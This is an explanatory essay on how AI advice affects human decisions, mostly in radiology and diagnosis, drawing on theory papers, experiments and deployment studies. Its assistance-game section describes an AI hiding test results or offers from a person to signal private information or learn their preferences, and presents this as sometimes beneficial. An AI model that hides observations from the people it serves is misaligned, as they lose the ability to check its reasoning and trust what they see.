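| All errors | 100 | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Cost of attention | 80 | 67 | 0 | 48 |

Both people make fewer errors overall with the machine but raise more false alarms. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill, so the person is more likely to reach the upper limit and say yes. The first person says yes to 125 patients alone and to 200 with the machine, and a tenth of those answers are wrong in both cases.

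The machine reduces effort for the first person and increases it for the second. Without the machine, the second person never studies a case, because the initial probability of 20% is below the lower limit of 25%. A flag raises the probability to 50%, and the case becomes worth studying. Boyacı and colleagues prove that, more generally, the machine increases effort when studying a case is demanding enough, so it can add work for the people with the least attention to spare.

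Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model, introducing a machine never lowers overall accuracy, even if the machine is imperfect or the person only partly trusts it. It can, however, increase the person's effort and particular types of error. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where two of the three authors work, warned in its summary that introducing a machine can be counter-productive, which is true in those two respects.

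### Why two states protect the decision

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask how far that guarantee extends. In their model, a person receives free advice, then chooses what else to learn at a cost, and then acts. They distinguish two quantities:

- Decision quality is the expected benefit of the final action.
- Net benefit is decision quality minus the cost of the information.

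The person maximises net benefit, while Chen and colleagues study decision quality. They prove that advice can never lower decision quality if there are only two possible states. This holds for any number of actions, any payoffs, and a broad class of costs that measure how much uncertainty the person removes.

The person with limits of 10% and 90% shows why. Starting anywhere between the limits, this person studies until 90% sure of one answer and so is right 90% of the time. Advice that leaves the probability between the limits doesn't change that. The study ends early only if advice moves the probability outside the limits, and the person is then more than 90% sure, so at least as sure as studying would have made them.

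Chen and colleagues express this with a curve, G, which gives the decision quality for each starting belief. Advice replaces one starting belief with several whose weighted average must equal the original. In the X-ray example, 40 patients at 5% and 60 at 30% average 20%. Advice is therefore guaranteed not to lower decision quality if and only if G is convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. For the person with limits of 10% and 90%, G is flat at 0.9 between the limits and rises on either side, so it is convex.

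But the X-ray example also had only two states, cancer or no cancer, and the decisions still got worse. The theorem assumes that people can gather any amount and kind of information, while the radiologist could only read the whole history, for a fixed amount of effort, or skip it. Blood tests and phone calls also come in fixed units, so I would not assume that the two-state result holds in hospitals.

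### Stopping the search too early

With three states, advice can lower decision quality even if the person can buy information in any amount. Chen and colleagues' example concerns a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The states have probabilities of 0.3 (low-risk), 0.6 (contraindicated) and 0.1 (severe), and information costs 1 per unit of entropy. The AI identifies every severe case without error but can't distinguish the other two groups. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

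| | Patients | Benefit of treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total benefit | | | 364 | 300 |

With the AI, the doctor treats 14 more severe patients and avoids harming nine others. But 133 low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them, and total benefit falls by 17.6%.

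Without advice, it was worth investigating who would benefit from treatment, because the search could find severe patients as well as low-risk ones. Once the AI has found the severe patients, a third of the rest are low-risk. Identifying all the low-risk patients would bring a benefit of 0.33 per patient at a cost of 0.64. A partial search isn't worthwhile either, so the doctor treats none of the remaining patients. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown".

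The two-state argument fails here because the AI doesn't provide the information that the doctor stops gathering. It identifies which patients are severe cases, but not which of the others are low-risk.

### Shifting attention to the routine category

Advice can also change what a person pays attention to without ending their search for information. In Chen and colleagues' second example, someone sorts patients into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct answer is worth 30 for an urgent patient and 5 for a routine one. Each urgent category has a probability of 12.7%, and the routine category has a probability of 62%.

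Without advice, the person never answers "routine", although most patients are routine. Naming one particular urgent category is worth 30 × 12.7% = 3.8 on average, while answering "routine" is worth 5 × 62% = 3.1. The person therefore uses all their attention to tell the three urgent categories apart.

In 80% of cases, the AI's advice raises the probability of the routine category to 70% and lowers each of the others to 10%. This makes the answer "routine" worth 3.5 and each urgent answer worth 3.0. The person answers "routine" about 85% of the time and gives much less attention to telling the urgent categories apart. In the remaining 20% of cases, the advice raises the probability of the urgent categories and the person studies harder, but the gain doesn't quite make up for the loss in the other 80%.

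Splitting decision quality into two parts shows what happens in both examples. The first part is what the person would achieve by acting immediately, and the second is what further information adds:

| | Treatment, no AI | Treatment, with AI | Sorting, no AI | Sorting, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting immediately | 0 | 0.300 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| Added by further information | 0.364 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
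| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 | 4.59 | 4.57 |
| Cost of information | 0.244 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Net benefit | 0.120 | 0.300 | 4.19 | 4.35 |

In each case the advice is useful by itself, but it displaces information worth slightly more. The loss in the sorting example is only 0.6%. Chen and colleagues built both examples to show that harm is possible. They check that the harm persists if the numbers change slightly, but we can't infer from this how common it is.

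Chen and colleagues study tasks where the goal is to name the right category and the effort of gathering information is proportional to entropy. They prove that advice never lowers decision quality in these tasks if every correct answer is worth the same. If some correct answers are worth more than others, advice can lower decision quality only when there are at least four categories.

### Better for the doctor, worse for the patient

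Net benefit rises in both examples, more than doubling in the treatment example. Whether the AI has done harm therefore depends on whose gains and losses count. If the 0.244 is money that a hospital spends on tests, the hospital has saved more than its patients have lost, and could use the savings to treat others. If it is the doctor's own attention, the doctor gains and the patients bear the loss. Chen and colleagues focus on decision quality partly because effort often falls on the decision-maker alone and an outsider can't easily observe it.

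When the effort of gathering information is proportional to entropy, advice never lowers net benefit. Under some other measures of effort, advice can lower both quantities, even for someone who reasons perfectly. The effort of learning depends on what a person already believes, so advice can make the next piece of information harder to get, and the person can't unlearn the AI's prediction.

Better advice can make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always pays 3 and two risky ones that pay 6 in the right state and −12 in the worst one. As the AI's advice goes from uninformative to perfect, decision quality first falls from 5.36 to 4.42 and then rises to 5.72. It falls because moderately informative advice discourages people from investigating but doesn't fully replace what they would have found.

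Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. If the AI's output takes more effort to understand than investigating the case directly, people ignore it and decide as well as they did before. If the output is easy to understand, they use it and may stop investigating. If the difficulty is in between, they may learn only a little from the advice and still investigate less. A clearer explanation of a prediction could therefore lead to worse decisions, even if nobody misunderstands it.

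### Radiologists who have both the history and the AI

Even when a history is available, people don't always use it. *CheXthought* (2026) is a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays. For images that came with clinical context, annotators mentioned the context in 54.9% of 84,515 readings, though some may have used it without mentioning it. Readings that mentioned it were somewhat more accurate (29.4% against 24.9%), but when readings were compared image by image, the average advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points. Context helped for 29.4% of images, hurt for 26.7% and made no difference for the rest. Given these results, a busy radiologist could reasonably skip some histories. The benefit was largest for conditions such as a collapsed lung, where the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray often names or implies the diagnosis.

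*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines whether AI advice makes people use a patient's history less. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the history and with and without an AI's predictions. The design was similar to that of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the history helped on average and the AI did not. Without the AI, the history brought radiologists closest to the benchmark, a fully informed assessment, in the cases where it was most valuable. With the AI, the pattern reversed, and radiologists given both the history and the predictions moved further from the benchmark in those cases.

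Some decline is rational, because even an ideal reasoner gains less from the history when the image evidence is more precise. Suppose the image evidence has a precision of 2 and the history a precision of 1. The history then reduces the expected squared error from 1/2 to 1/3, or by 0.167. If an AI raises the precision of the image evidence to 3, the history reduces the error from 1/3 to 1/4, or by only 0.083.

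The decline in the experiment was about 2.6 times what this kind of reweighting would justify. In the invented example, the same ratio would give a decline of 0.217, which is more than the history originally contributed. The history's contribution would fall to −0.05, so the radiologist would do better without it.

The decline appeared at every level of diagnostic ambiguity and in all but the most skilled group of radiologists. A hospital therefore couldn't avoid it just by limiting the AI to ambiguous cases or to less skilled staff.

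### Less effort or less attention

Radiologists might have neglected the history to save effort, as the doctor in the treatment example did. The benchmark for ideal reweighting accounts for the AI's precision but not for the effort of reading the history, so a rational radiologist might reduce their use of the history by more than the benchmark implies. This explanation is also consistent with the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which people put in less effort when they saw the AI's prediction.

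The INSEAD evidence suggests instead that attention shifted. When the AI's prediction was displayed, radiologists remained active, but they engaged less with the history and kept their assessments closer to the prediction. This is hard to explain as a rational way to save effort. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the effort of gathering information is proportional to entropy, advice that lowers decision quality always reduces the total effort people put into gathering it. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also took slightly longer when they had the AI's predictions.

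Total time is a rough measure, though, because time spent reading the AI's output could hide a cut in the time spent on the history. A better test would measure time on the history separately. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, the public registration of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, includes among its secondary outcomes the time and effort spent on the X-ray and on the clinical history, with and without the AI.

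If radiologists are saving effort, a hospital could pay for more reading time or make histories quicker to read. But if the prediction draws their attention away from the history, extra time might not help.

### Five years of AI alerts for lung clots

Experiments may exaggerate these effects, since participants have little time to get used to an AI and no patient depends on their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI in ordinary use at a large US health system, with data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The AI detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

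Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's clot alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the change could be learning, as radiologists found out which alerts were right, or automation bias, a growing habit of deferring to the AI. Radiologists would also reject fewer alerts if they had stopped checking them against what they knew about the patient.

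Other results are reassuring. The number of scans grew by 16%, and the average radiologist's monthly number rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly unchanged. If the AI had led radiologists to neglect important information on a large scale, one might expect more patients to have died.

Neither measure is precise enough to rule out a smaller effect. The 3.6 hours include time in the queue, so they are a poor measure of reading time. Many things besides the radiologist's attention affect mortality, and the comparison is between periods, not between similar patients with and without the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the system's causal effects using its staggered introduction at eight sites. Follow-up scans can't resolve the question either, because only 3.8%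 of patients who had a first scan with the AI had another within 30 days, and treatment could have dissolved a clot in the meantime.

The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert, which is a rough sign of engagement with the AI:

| Radiologists' engagement | Alerts they hovered over | Agreement when the AI detected a clot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 8% | 81% |
| Moderate | 26% | 91% |
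| High | 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and the third examined its alerts critically. If so, people who ignore the AI and people who check it carefully can disagree with it equally often, so agreement rates alone are a poor guide to how people use their own information.

The study gives some reason to worry less about large harm, but it is weaker evidence about the INSEAD finding, because none of its main results concerns how much of a patient's history radiologists read. It also includes only patients whom doctors suspected of having a clot, so those doctors had already used some of the context when they ordered the scans.

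An alert about a clot could draw a radiologist's attention away from pneumonia or a tumour on the same scan. The two-state theorem would offer some reassurance if the only question were whether a clot was present. Agreement about clots would not reveal whether radiologists were missing other findings. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, record reviews and searches as well as final decisions. For the lung-clot system, that would mean logging when radiologists open a patient's history as well as when they hover over an alert.

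## When one side holds most of the information

In most experiments so far, people had information about the case that the AI lacked, such as a patient's history or a photograph of a house. The difference premise requires such gaps to exist outside the laboratory too. How long these gaps last depends largely on what an AI can access.

### Overlap as AI improves

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, should stay roughly constant as AI improves. They divide the cues about a case into those an AI could access, such as test results, and those it could not, such as what a doctor sees during an examination. In their model, a better AI reads more of the accessible cues, drawing them at random. If the doctor has a third of the accessible cues, the doctor will already know about a third of what the AI reads, whether it reads a few cues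 or all of them. They expect this to hold while an AI's sources stay much the same, for example across successive GPT models that learn mostly from web text.

Suppose there are 100 cues about a patient, and an AI can access 60 of them. The doctor has 30 cues, 20 from the accessible pool and 10 from talking to the patient. On average, the numbers change as follows:

| | Cues the AI has | Shared with the doctor | Overlap | Cues only the doctor has |
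| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early AI | 15 | 5 | 33% | 25 |
| Better AI | 30 | 10 | 33% | 20 |
| AI with the whole pool | 60 | 20 | 33% | 10 |
| Whole pool and a recording of the consultation | 70 | 30 | 43% | 0 |
| Whole pool and a new sensor | 90 | 20 | 22% | 10 |

Overlap stays at 33% in the first three rows, but the number of cues that only the doctor has falls from 25 to 10. The doctor's contribution can therefore shrink even when overlap stays the same.

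In the last two rows, the pool is no longer fixed. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can change when an AI gains new kinds of data or sensors, or when people change how they work. A recording of the consultation would give the AI everything the doctor learned from the patient, so the doctor could add only skill. A sensor that detects 30 cues nobody had before would reduce the overlap, even though it would make the AI much stronger.

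Changes in people's work can be harder to detect. Once the AI has the whole pool, doctors who stop reading test results reduce the overlap, but the pair still has those results through the AI. If doctors stop talking to patients instead, the overlap stays the same, but the pair loses ten cues.

The random draw is also a simplification. Developers may start with textbooks and journals, which doctors have studied too, and add less familiar data later. Overlap would then start high and fall as the AI improved.

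### Photographs and records an AI can now read

In the house-price experiment, some people had extra information only because the researchers kept the photographs from the AI. Current AI models can read images, so a company building such a tool today would have little reason to leave the photographs out. The participants without photographs, whose advantage over the AI was small enough to be chance, may be a better guide to what would happen with such a tool. People might still notice things in a photograph that the AI overlooks, but that would be a difference in capability rather than information. To have information the AI lacks, an appraiser would need to visit the house, where they might smell damp or hear road noise.

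Access to documents can give an AI the information advantage that humans usually have. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves and then gets worse. The doctors suspect that the medication isn't working. An AI searches the patient's records, which the doctors could also have read, and finds a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. It correctly suggests lupus as the explanation.

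Some information gaps exist only because of rules or costs. For example, clinical histories would need a privacy review before CheXpert could train on them. A cheaper way to remove identifying details could close that gap even if AI got no better at reading X-rays.

### An AI that asks its own questions

Even a complete record contains only what somebody asked about and wrote down. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that starts with a patient's initial complaint and decides for itself what else to find out. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical examination, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

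IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses in two sets of simulated cases:

| | AI | Generalist physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. The AI's tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as theirs.

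Most of this ability comes from the language model inside the system. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and Microsoft's system added only about four percentage points. In the emergency cases, Microsoft's system did not noticeably improve the results.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for contrary evidence. Another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency.

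In one of their cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. Here the AI obtained the kind of contextual information that was left to the doctor in earlier examples.

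The 2025 results also suggest that better models still need to gather information. Without the panel, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850, while the weaker GPT-4o solved 49.3% and ordered tests averaging $2,745. Nori and colleagues think weaker models considered fewer diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have settled the diagnosis.

### What a written case leaves out

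In the 2025 version, the questions went to another language model, called the gatekeeper, instead of a patient. The gatekeeper held the full case file and answered requests from both the AI and the physicians. Both could therefore obtain the same information, so their scores differed because of capability, which includes skill in choosing questions. The system in the 2026 study also relied on an AI agent that retrieved details from existing records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

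When someone requested a detail missing from the case file, the 2025 gatekeeper invented a plausible answer that fitted the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had first tried the reply "Not Available", but this hinted that the question was off track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers found only eight potential problems, and no answer revealed the diagnosis. Inventing answers is a sensible way to avoid giving hints, but it can't recover what a doctor noticed at the bedside and left out of the file. The simulation therefore excluded much of the information that a person would be most likely to add. The gatekeeper also replied in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget, mislead or describe a symptom vaguely.

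The 2025 study included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The physicians also worked alone, and none were specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison, since a generalist would normally refer such cases. The physicians' access to help probably matters. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study, who could not search online or use other outside resources, solved an average of 20% of the cases they attempted, compared with 36% in the 2026 study, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

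The published scores are for the AI alone and physicians alone, so they can't show whether a physician would have added anything to the AI.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) provides some evidence from real patients. In the study, an AI called AMIE took histories by text chat from people with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE had no access to their health records, yet its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Unlike CheXpert, AMIE collected the history itself, and a clinic could supply the records it lacked. The study was a small step towards ordinary use, and the researchers call for larger comparisons.

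Microsoft is also working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Inc. Russia reports that patients who agree will receive their usual care while MAI-DxO makes recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. This comparison could include bedside observations that a written case leaves out.

### Many fixed facts or a few chosen ones

Before AI could ask questions, a common argument for human judgment was that a doctor can adapt to the patient. An algorithm with a fixed list of inputs may record dizziness but never find out that the patient is fasting. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask when this ability to adapt makes up for a person's smaller capacity to process information.

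In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a patient has n yes-or-no facts, and a function turns the complete set into a severity. The doctor and the algorithm both see standard facts, such as symptoms and laboratory tests. The algorithm also sees a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for every patient. The doctor sees a smaller share, but can see different facts for different patients. Iakovlev and Liang don't model the conversation, but assume, in the doctor's favor, that it uncovers whichever facts lead to the best result for the patient. The value of context is the improvement over a doctor who sees only the standard facts.

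They prove that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts about the patient grows. Patients who want an accurate assessment should then prefer the algorithm. If the doctor sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, 14 facts are enough for this to hold, under a mild condition on the patient's preferences.

An example with 14 facts, none of them standard, shows why. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations of answers. Suppose each combination has a severity drawn independently with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm that sees 12 facts narrows the possibilities to four combinations, whose average typically differs from the overall average by about 0.5. A doctor who learns one fact still has 8,192 combinations to average over, and the average of so many is almost the same as the overall average. Even the most revealing of the 14 facts would typically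 move the estimate by less than 0.02.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that patients may know what the standard facts imply but have no idea beforehand which of the other facts matter, or whether a "yes" is good or bad news. The facts are then rather like the two coins in the earlier example, because a few of them reveal very little without the rest. Iakovlev and Liang also assume at first that severity doesn't become more predictable as the number of facts grows, but they show that the result can hold without this assumption.

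Context can remain valuable when exchangeability fails. In one of Iakovlev and Liang's examples, a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor can change the assessment considerably. The professor's broken leg is similar, because everyone knows what it implies. Context can also remain valuable if only a few facts matter and a conversation can cover them all. Iakovlev and Liang suggest that a medical task could come to meet this condition once researchers work out which image features predict a disease.

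A different exception applies to people who don't benefit from accuracy. Suppose a worker's wage equals an evaluator's estimate of their ability, and the worker dislikes risk. With enough facts, the worker should prefer the human evaluator, who knows less than the AI and therefore gives less variable estimates.

Much of what doctors ask about has known effects, so the theorem is a poor guide to the value of a good medical history. It is more relevant to the idea of keeping a human involved in case an unusual circumstance turns out to matter in a way nobody can specify. Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected gain from choosing among facts with unknown effects still vanishes once the facts with known effects are taken into account.

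They also leave out information that only the human can access, and they compare the doctor with the algorithm without considering what the two could do together. Their argument therefore weakens one reason to expect people to contribute, which is that they can choose what to ask, but it doesn't affect the case for using information that an AI can't get. MAI-DxO can now also choose different questions for different patients.

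### Private information in games with a shared goal

An AI that has nearly every fact about a case may still not know what the person wants. Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and an AI try to maximise the same payoff, but the AI is uncertain what that payoff is. In a partially observable assistance game, each also sees only part of the situation. Using such games, Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why a helpful assistant might interfere with what the person can observe (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2024).

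One reason an AI might limit what a human sees is to communicate private information. Suppose a drug would help 50 of 100 patients, and a test will show which ones. An AI knows from old records which 20 patients are allergic to the drug, which would help half of them. The AI can't send messages and can only decide, before the test results arrive, whose results the doctor will see. For patients without the allergy, a full dose is worth 10 if the drug helps and −2 if it doesn't. For allergic patients, a full dose is worth −20 either way. A half dose causes no allergic reaction, so for every patient it is worth 3 if the drug helps and −2 if it doesn't.

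| What the AI does | What the doctor does | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows every result | Gives a full dose to the 50 with positive results | 200 |
| Hides the allergic patients' results | Gives a full dose to 40, and a half dose to the 20 with missing results | 410 |
| Shows every result and names the allergic patients | Gives a full dose to 40 and a half dose to 10 | 430 |

If the doctor knows the AI's policy, she can take a missing result as a warning of an allergy. Hiding results more than doubles the benefit, but ten allergic patients whom the drug can't help then get half doses. Emmons and colleagues likewise find that interference can communicate an assistant's private information while destroying useful information. If the AI in this example could send messages, it would have no reason to hide anything.

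The example is consistent with the result that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker. A doctor who already knew about the allergies would do better with all the test results than without them. Hiding some results helps only because the doctor learns about the allergies from what is hidden.

An assistant may also hide something to learn what the person wants. Suppose an AI will book ten future hotels for each of many travellers. Half prefer quiet hotels and half prefer central ones, but the AI doesn't know who prefers which. A hotel of the preferred kind is worth 2 and the other kind 0. Tonight the travellers choose for themselves, and the central hotel is offering a free upgrade worth 3. If they see the offer and think only about tonight, they all choose the central hotel and the AI learns nothing. If the AI hides the offer, their choices reveal their preferences:

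| | Tonight | Ten later bookings | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shows the upgrade | 4.0 | 10 | 14.0 |
| AI hides the upgrade | 3.5 | 20 | 23.5 |
| AI shows the upgrade, and travellers state their preferences | 4.0 | 20 | 24.0 |

Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or has a channel for communicating preferences. In the example, travellers who thought ahead could turn down the upgrade and choose the quiet hotel to show the AI what they like. That would also give an average of 23.5 without hiding anything, but the AI would have to interpret the choice as a signal of their preference. Stating the preference is simpler and lets everyone enjoy the upgrade.

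An assistant's remaining incentive to hide information arises when people choose irrationally, because the information might lead them to a worse decision. All these results assume that the AI shares the person's goal. Someone who notices that a test result is missing can't tell from that alone whether the AI is being helpful, so a way for the AI to explain what it did would be valuable for that reason too.

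A communication channel matters most for information the AI can't get from its own data. An AI might learn almost everything about a tumour (the state, in the terms used earlier) from records and sensors, but not how a particular patient weighs a longer life against the side effects of treatment (the loss).

### Who has context to add

People differ in what they can add to the same AI. Suppose the AI has 60 cues about a patient, and either a specialist or a family doctor could work with it. The specialist knows 40 of the AI's cues and two others. The family doctor knows only ten of the AI's cues, but has learned ten others from talking to the patient. The table gives the expected squared errors if they could pool every cue, scaled so that a single cue has an error of 1,000:

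| | Specialist | Family doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 23.8 | 50.0 |
| AI alone | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Person with AI | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| Reduction from adding the AI | 7.7 | 35.7 |

Like the expert appraiser, the specialist is more accurate alone but gains less from the AI, here about a fifth as much as the family doctor. The family doctor is the better partner because the doctor and the AI have 70 different cues between them, while the specialist and the AI have 62. A specialist who had also talked to the patient at length could contribute expertise and context, so the result depends on who has talked to the patient rather than on job title.

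Experts can gain more than others from information that needs interpretation. A note about lupus is more useful to someone who knows that the disease can inflame the heart. The cue model leaves this out, because every cue in it is equally useful to everyone. It also omits errors in combining information. For example, an expert who has much of the same evidence as the AI could count more of it twice.

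Much medical context comes from the patient. A doctor learns it only by asking, and loses that advantage over an AI if the AI takes the history. The patient still has the information, but may not know that it matters or may prefer not to mention it. The Chernobyl resident could volunteer the relevant fact because its effect was well known, while the patient who had drunk hand sanitizer admitted it only when asked directly.

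## Deciding who should see what

An organisation that could give its AI every record and interview still has to decide whether it should. The strong conclusion is that some differences in what people and AI can see are worth keeping or creating on purpose. The main objection comes from the result that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker. Keeping information separate can therefore, at best, bring real people closer to ideal use of all the evidence that a person and an AI have between them.

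### Where separation can help

The clearest case for withholding evidence from an AI is when the person would otherwise count it twice. In the earlier model of this problem, an AI with a precision of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.67 raised the person's expected loss from 0.500 to 0.507. If the developer removes the shared evidence from the AI, its precision falls to 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165, and its loss when it decides alone rises from 0.667 to 0.858. But the person is now right to treat its estimate as independent, and their loss with the AI falls to 1/2.165 = 0.462, the same as for an ideal reasoner with all the raw evidence. This works only if the developer knows what evidence the person already has, and it makes the AI much worse at any case it has to decide alone.

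Limited attention is another reason. People who review evidence that the AI has already used have less time for anything new, and an AI's prediction can lead radiologists to pay less attention to the patient's history.

People who have seen an AI's answer may also repeat its errors, which makes them a poor check on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. About three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the group was right and Sonnet was wrong, so the groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

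When people could choose from three answers suggested by Sonnet, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions it got wrong. On the questions Gemini got wrong, people were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with a different kind of help from Gemini. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5%) because people did better where the AI was right, so it would not show the loss of useful corrections. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Unaided people's errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), which is a reason to prefer a person to a second model as a check.

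This supports hiding the AI's answer until the person has formed a view, but not hiding evidence from the AI. The person loses little by seeing the answer later, whereas evidence the AI never receives can't improve its prediction.

### Training AI on what people miss

A developer can create a useful difference between people and an AI without hiding information, by training the AI on cases that people find hard. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar did this for scientific discovery and medical diagnosis in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), and their human-machine teams outperformed both people and machines working alone.

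*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that takes over whole decisions without review. The person and the AI see different features of each case, and the person hands over the types of case in which they expect the AI to do better. If travellers never let a booking agent arrange business trips because it doesn't have their employer's rules, the developer should train it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business ones. The paper proves that the best delegate can be better than the most accurate standalone AI by an arbitrarily large margin.

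Finding the best design for an AI that people delegate cases to is computationally hard in general. A developer can instead retrain the AI on the cases people hand over, see which cases they hand over next, and repeat. In simulations, this often worked well but did not always find the best design.

Specialising can also cost the AI its users' trust. In a model by Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, people ignore the AI when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the confident cases. Suppose a person is right in 60% of the unsure cases:

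| | AI trained on hard cases | More conventional AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's accuracy when the person is unsure | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement when the person is confident | 60% | 90% |
| Person's accuracy with the AI when unsure | 78% | 82.5% |

The specialised AI is more accurate where the person needs help, but the person follows it too rarely to benefit.

As a remedy, Amin, Yin and Khanna propose using two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate where they are not. In a simulation based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, but nobody used the system itself. The first model also learns to imitate people's confident judgments, including the wrong ones, so its agreement is no evidence that they are right.

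### Judging separately before comparing

In the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT), a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It uses ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three.

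The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree:

| | Share of all cases | Right after AI advice | Right after a tiebreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice mostly keep their original answer, whether or not it is right. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend and sides with the AI more often, which helps because the AI is usually right. But when the AI is wrong, using a tiebreaker does about 12 points worse than giving advice. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so the tiebreaker often repeats the AI's mistake. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again. Independent judgments may therefore not be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to catch rare AI errors.

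Berger, Analytis and colleagues also give a formula for the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. It implies that the tree beats the AI alone exactly when

(person's odds of being right)² > AI's odds of being right

An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the people need odds above 2 to 1, or an accuracy above 67%. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, they need about 81%. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, so following the AI would be much better.

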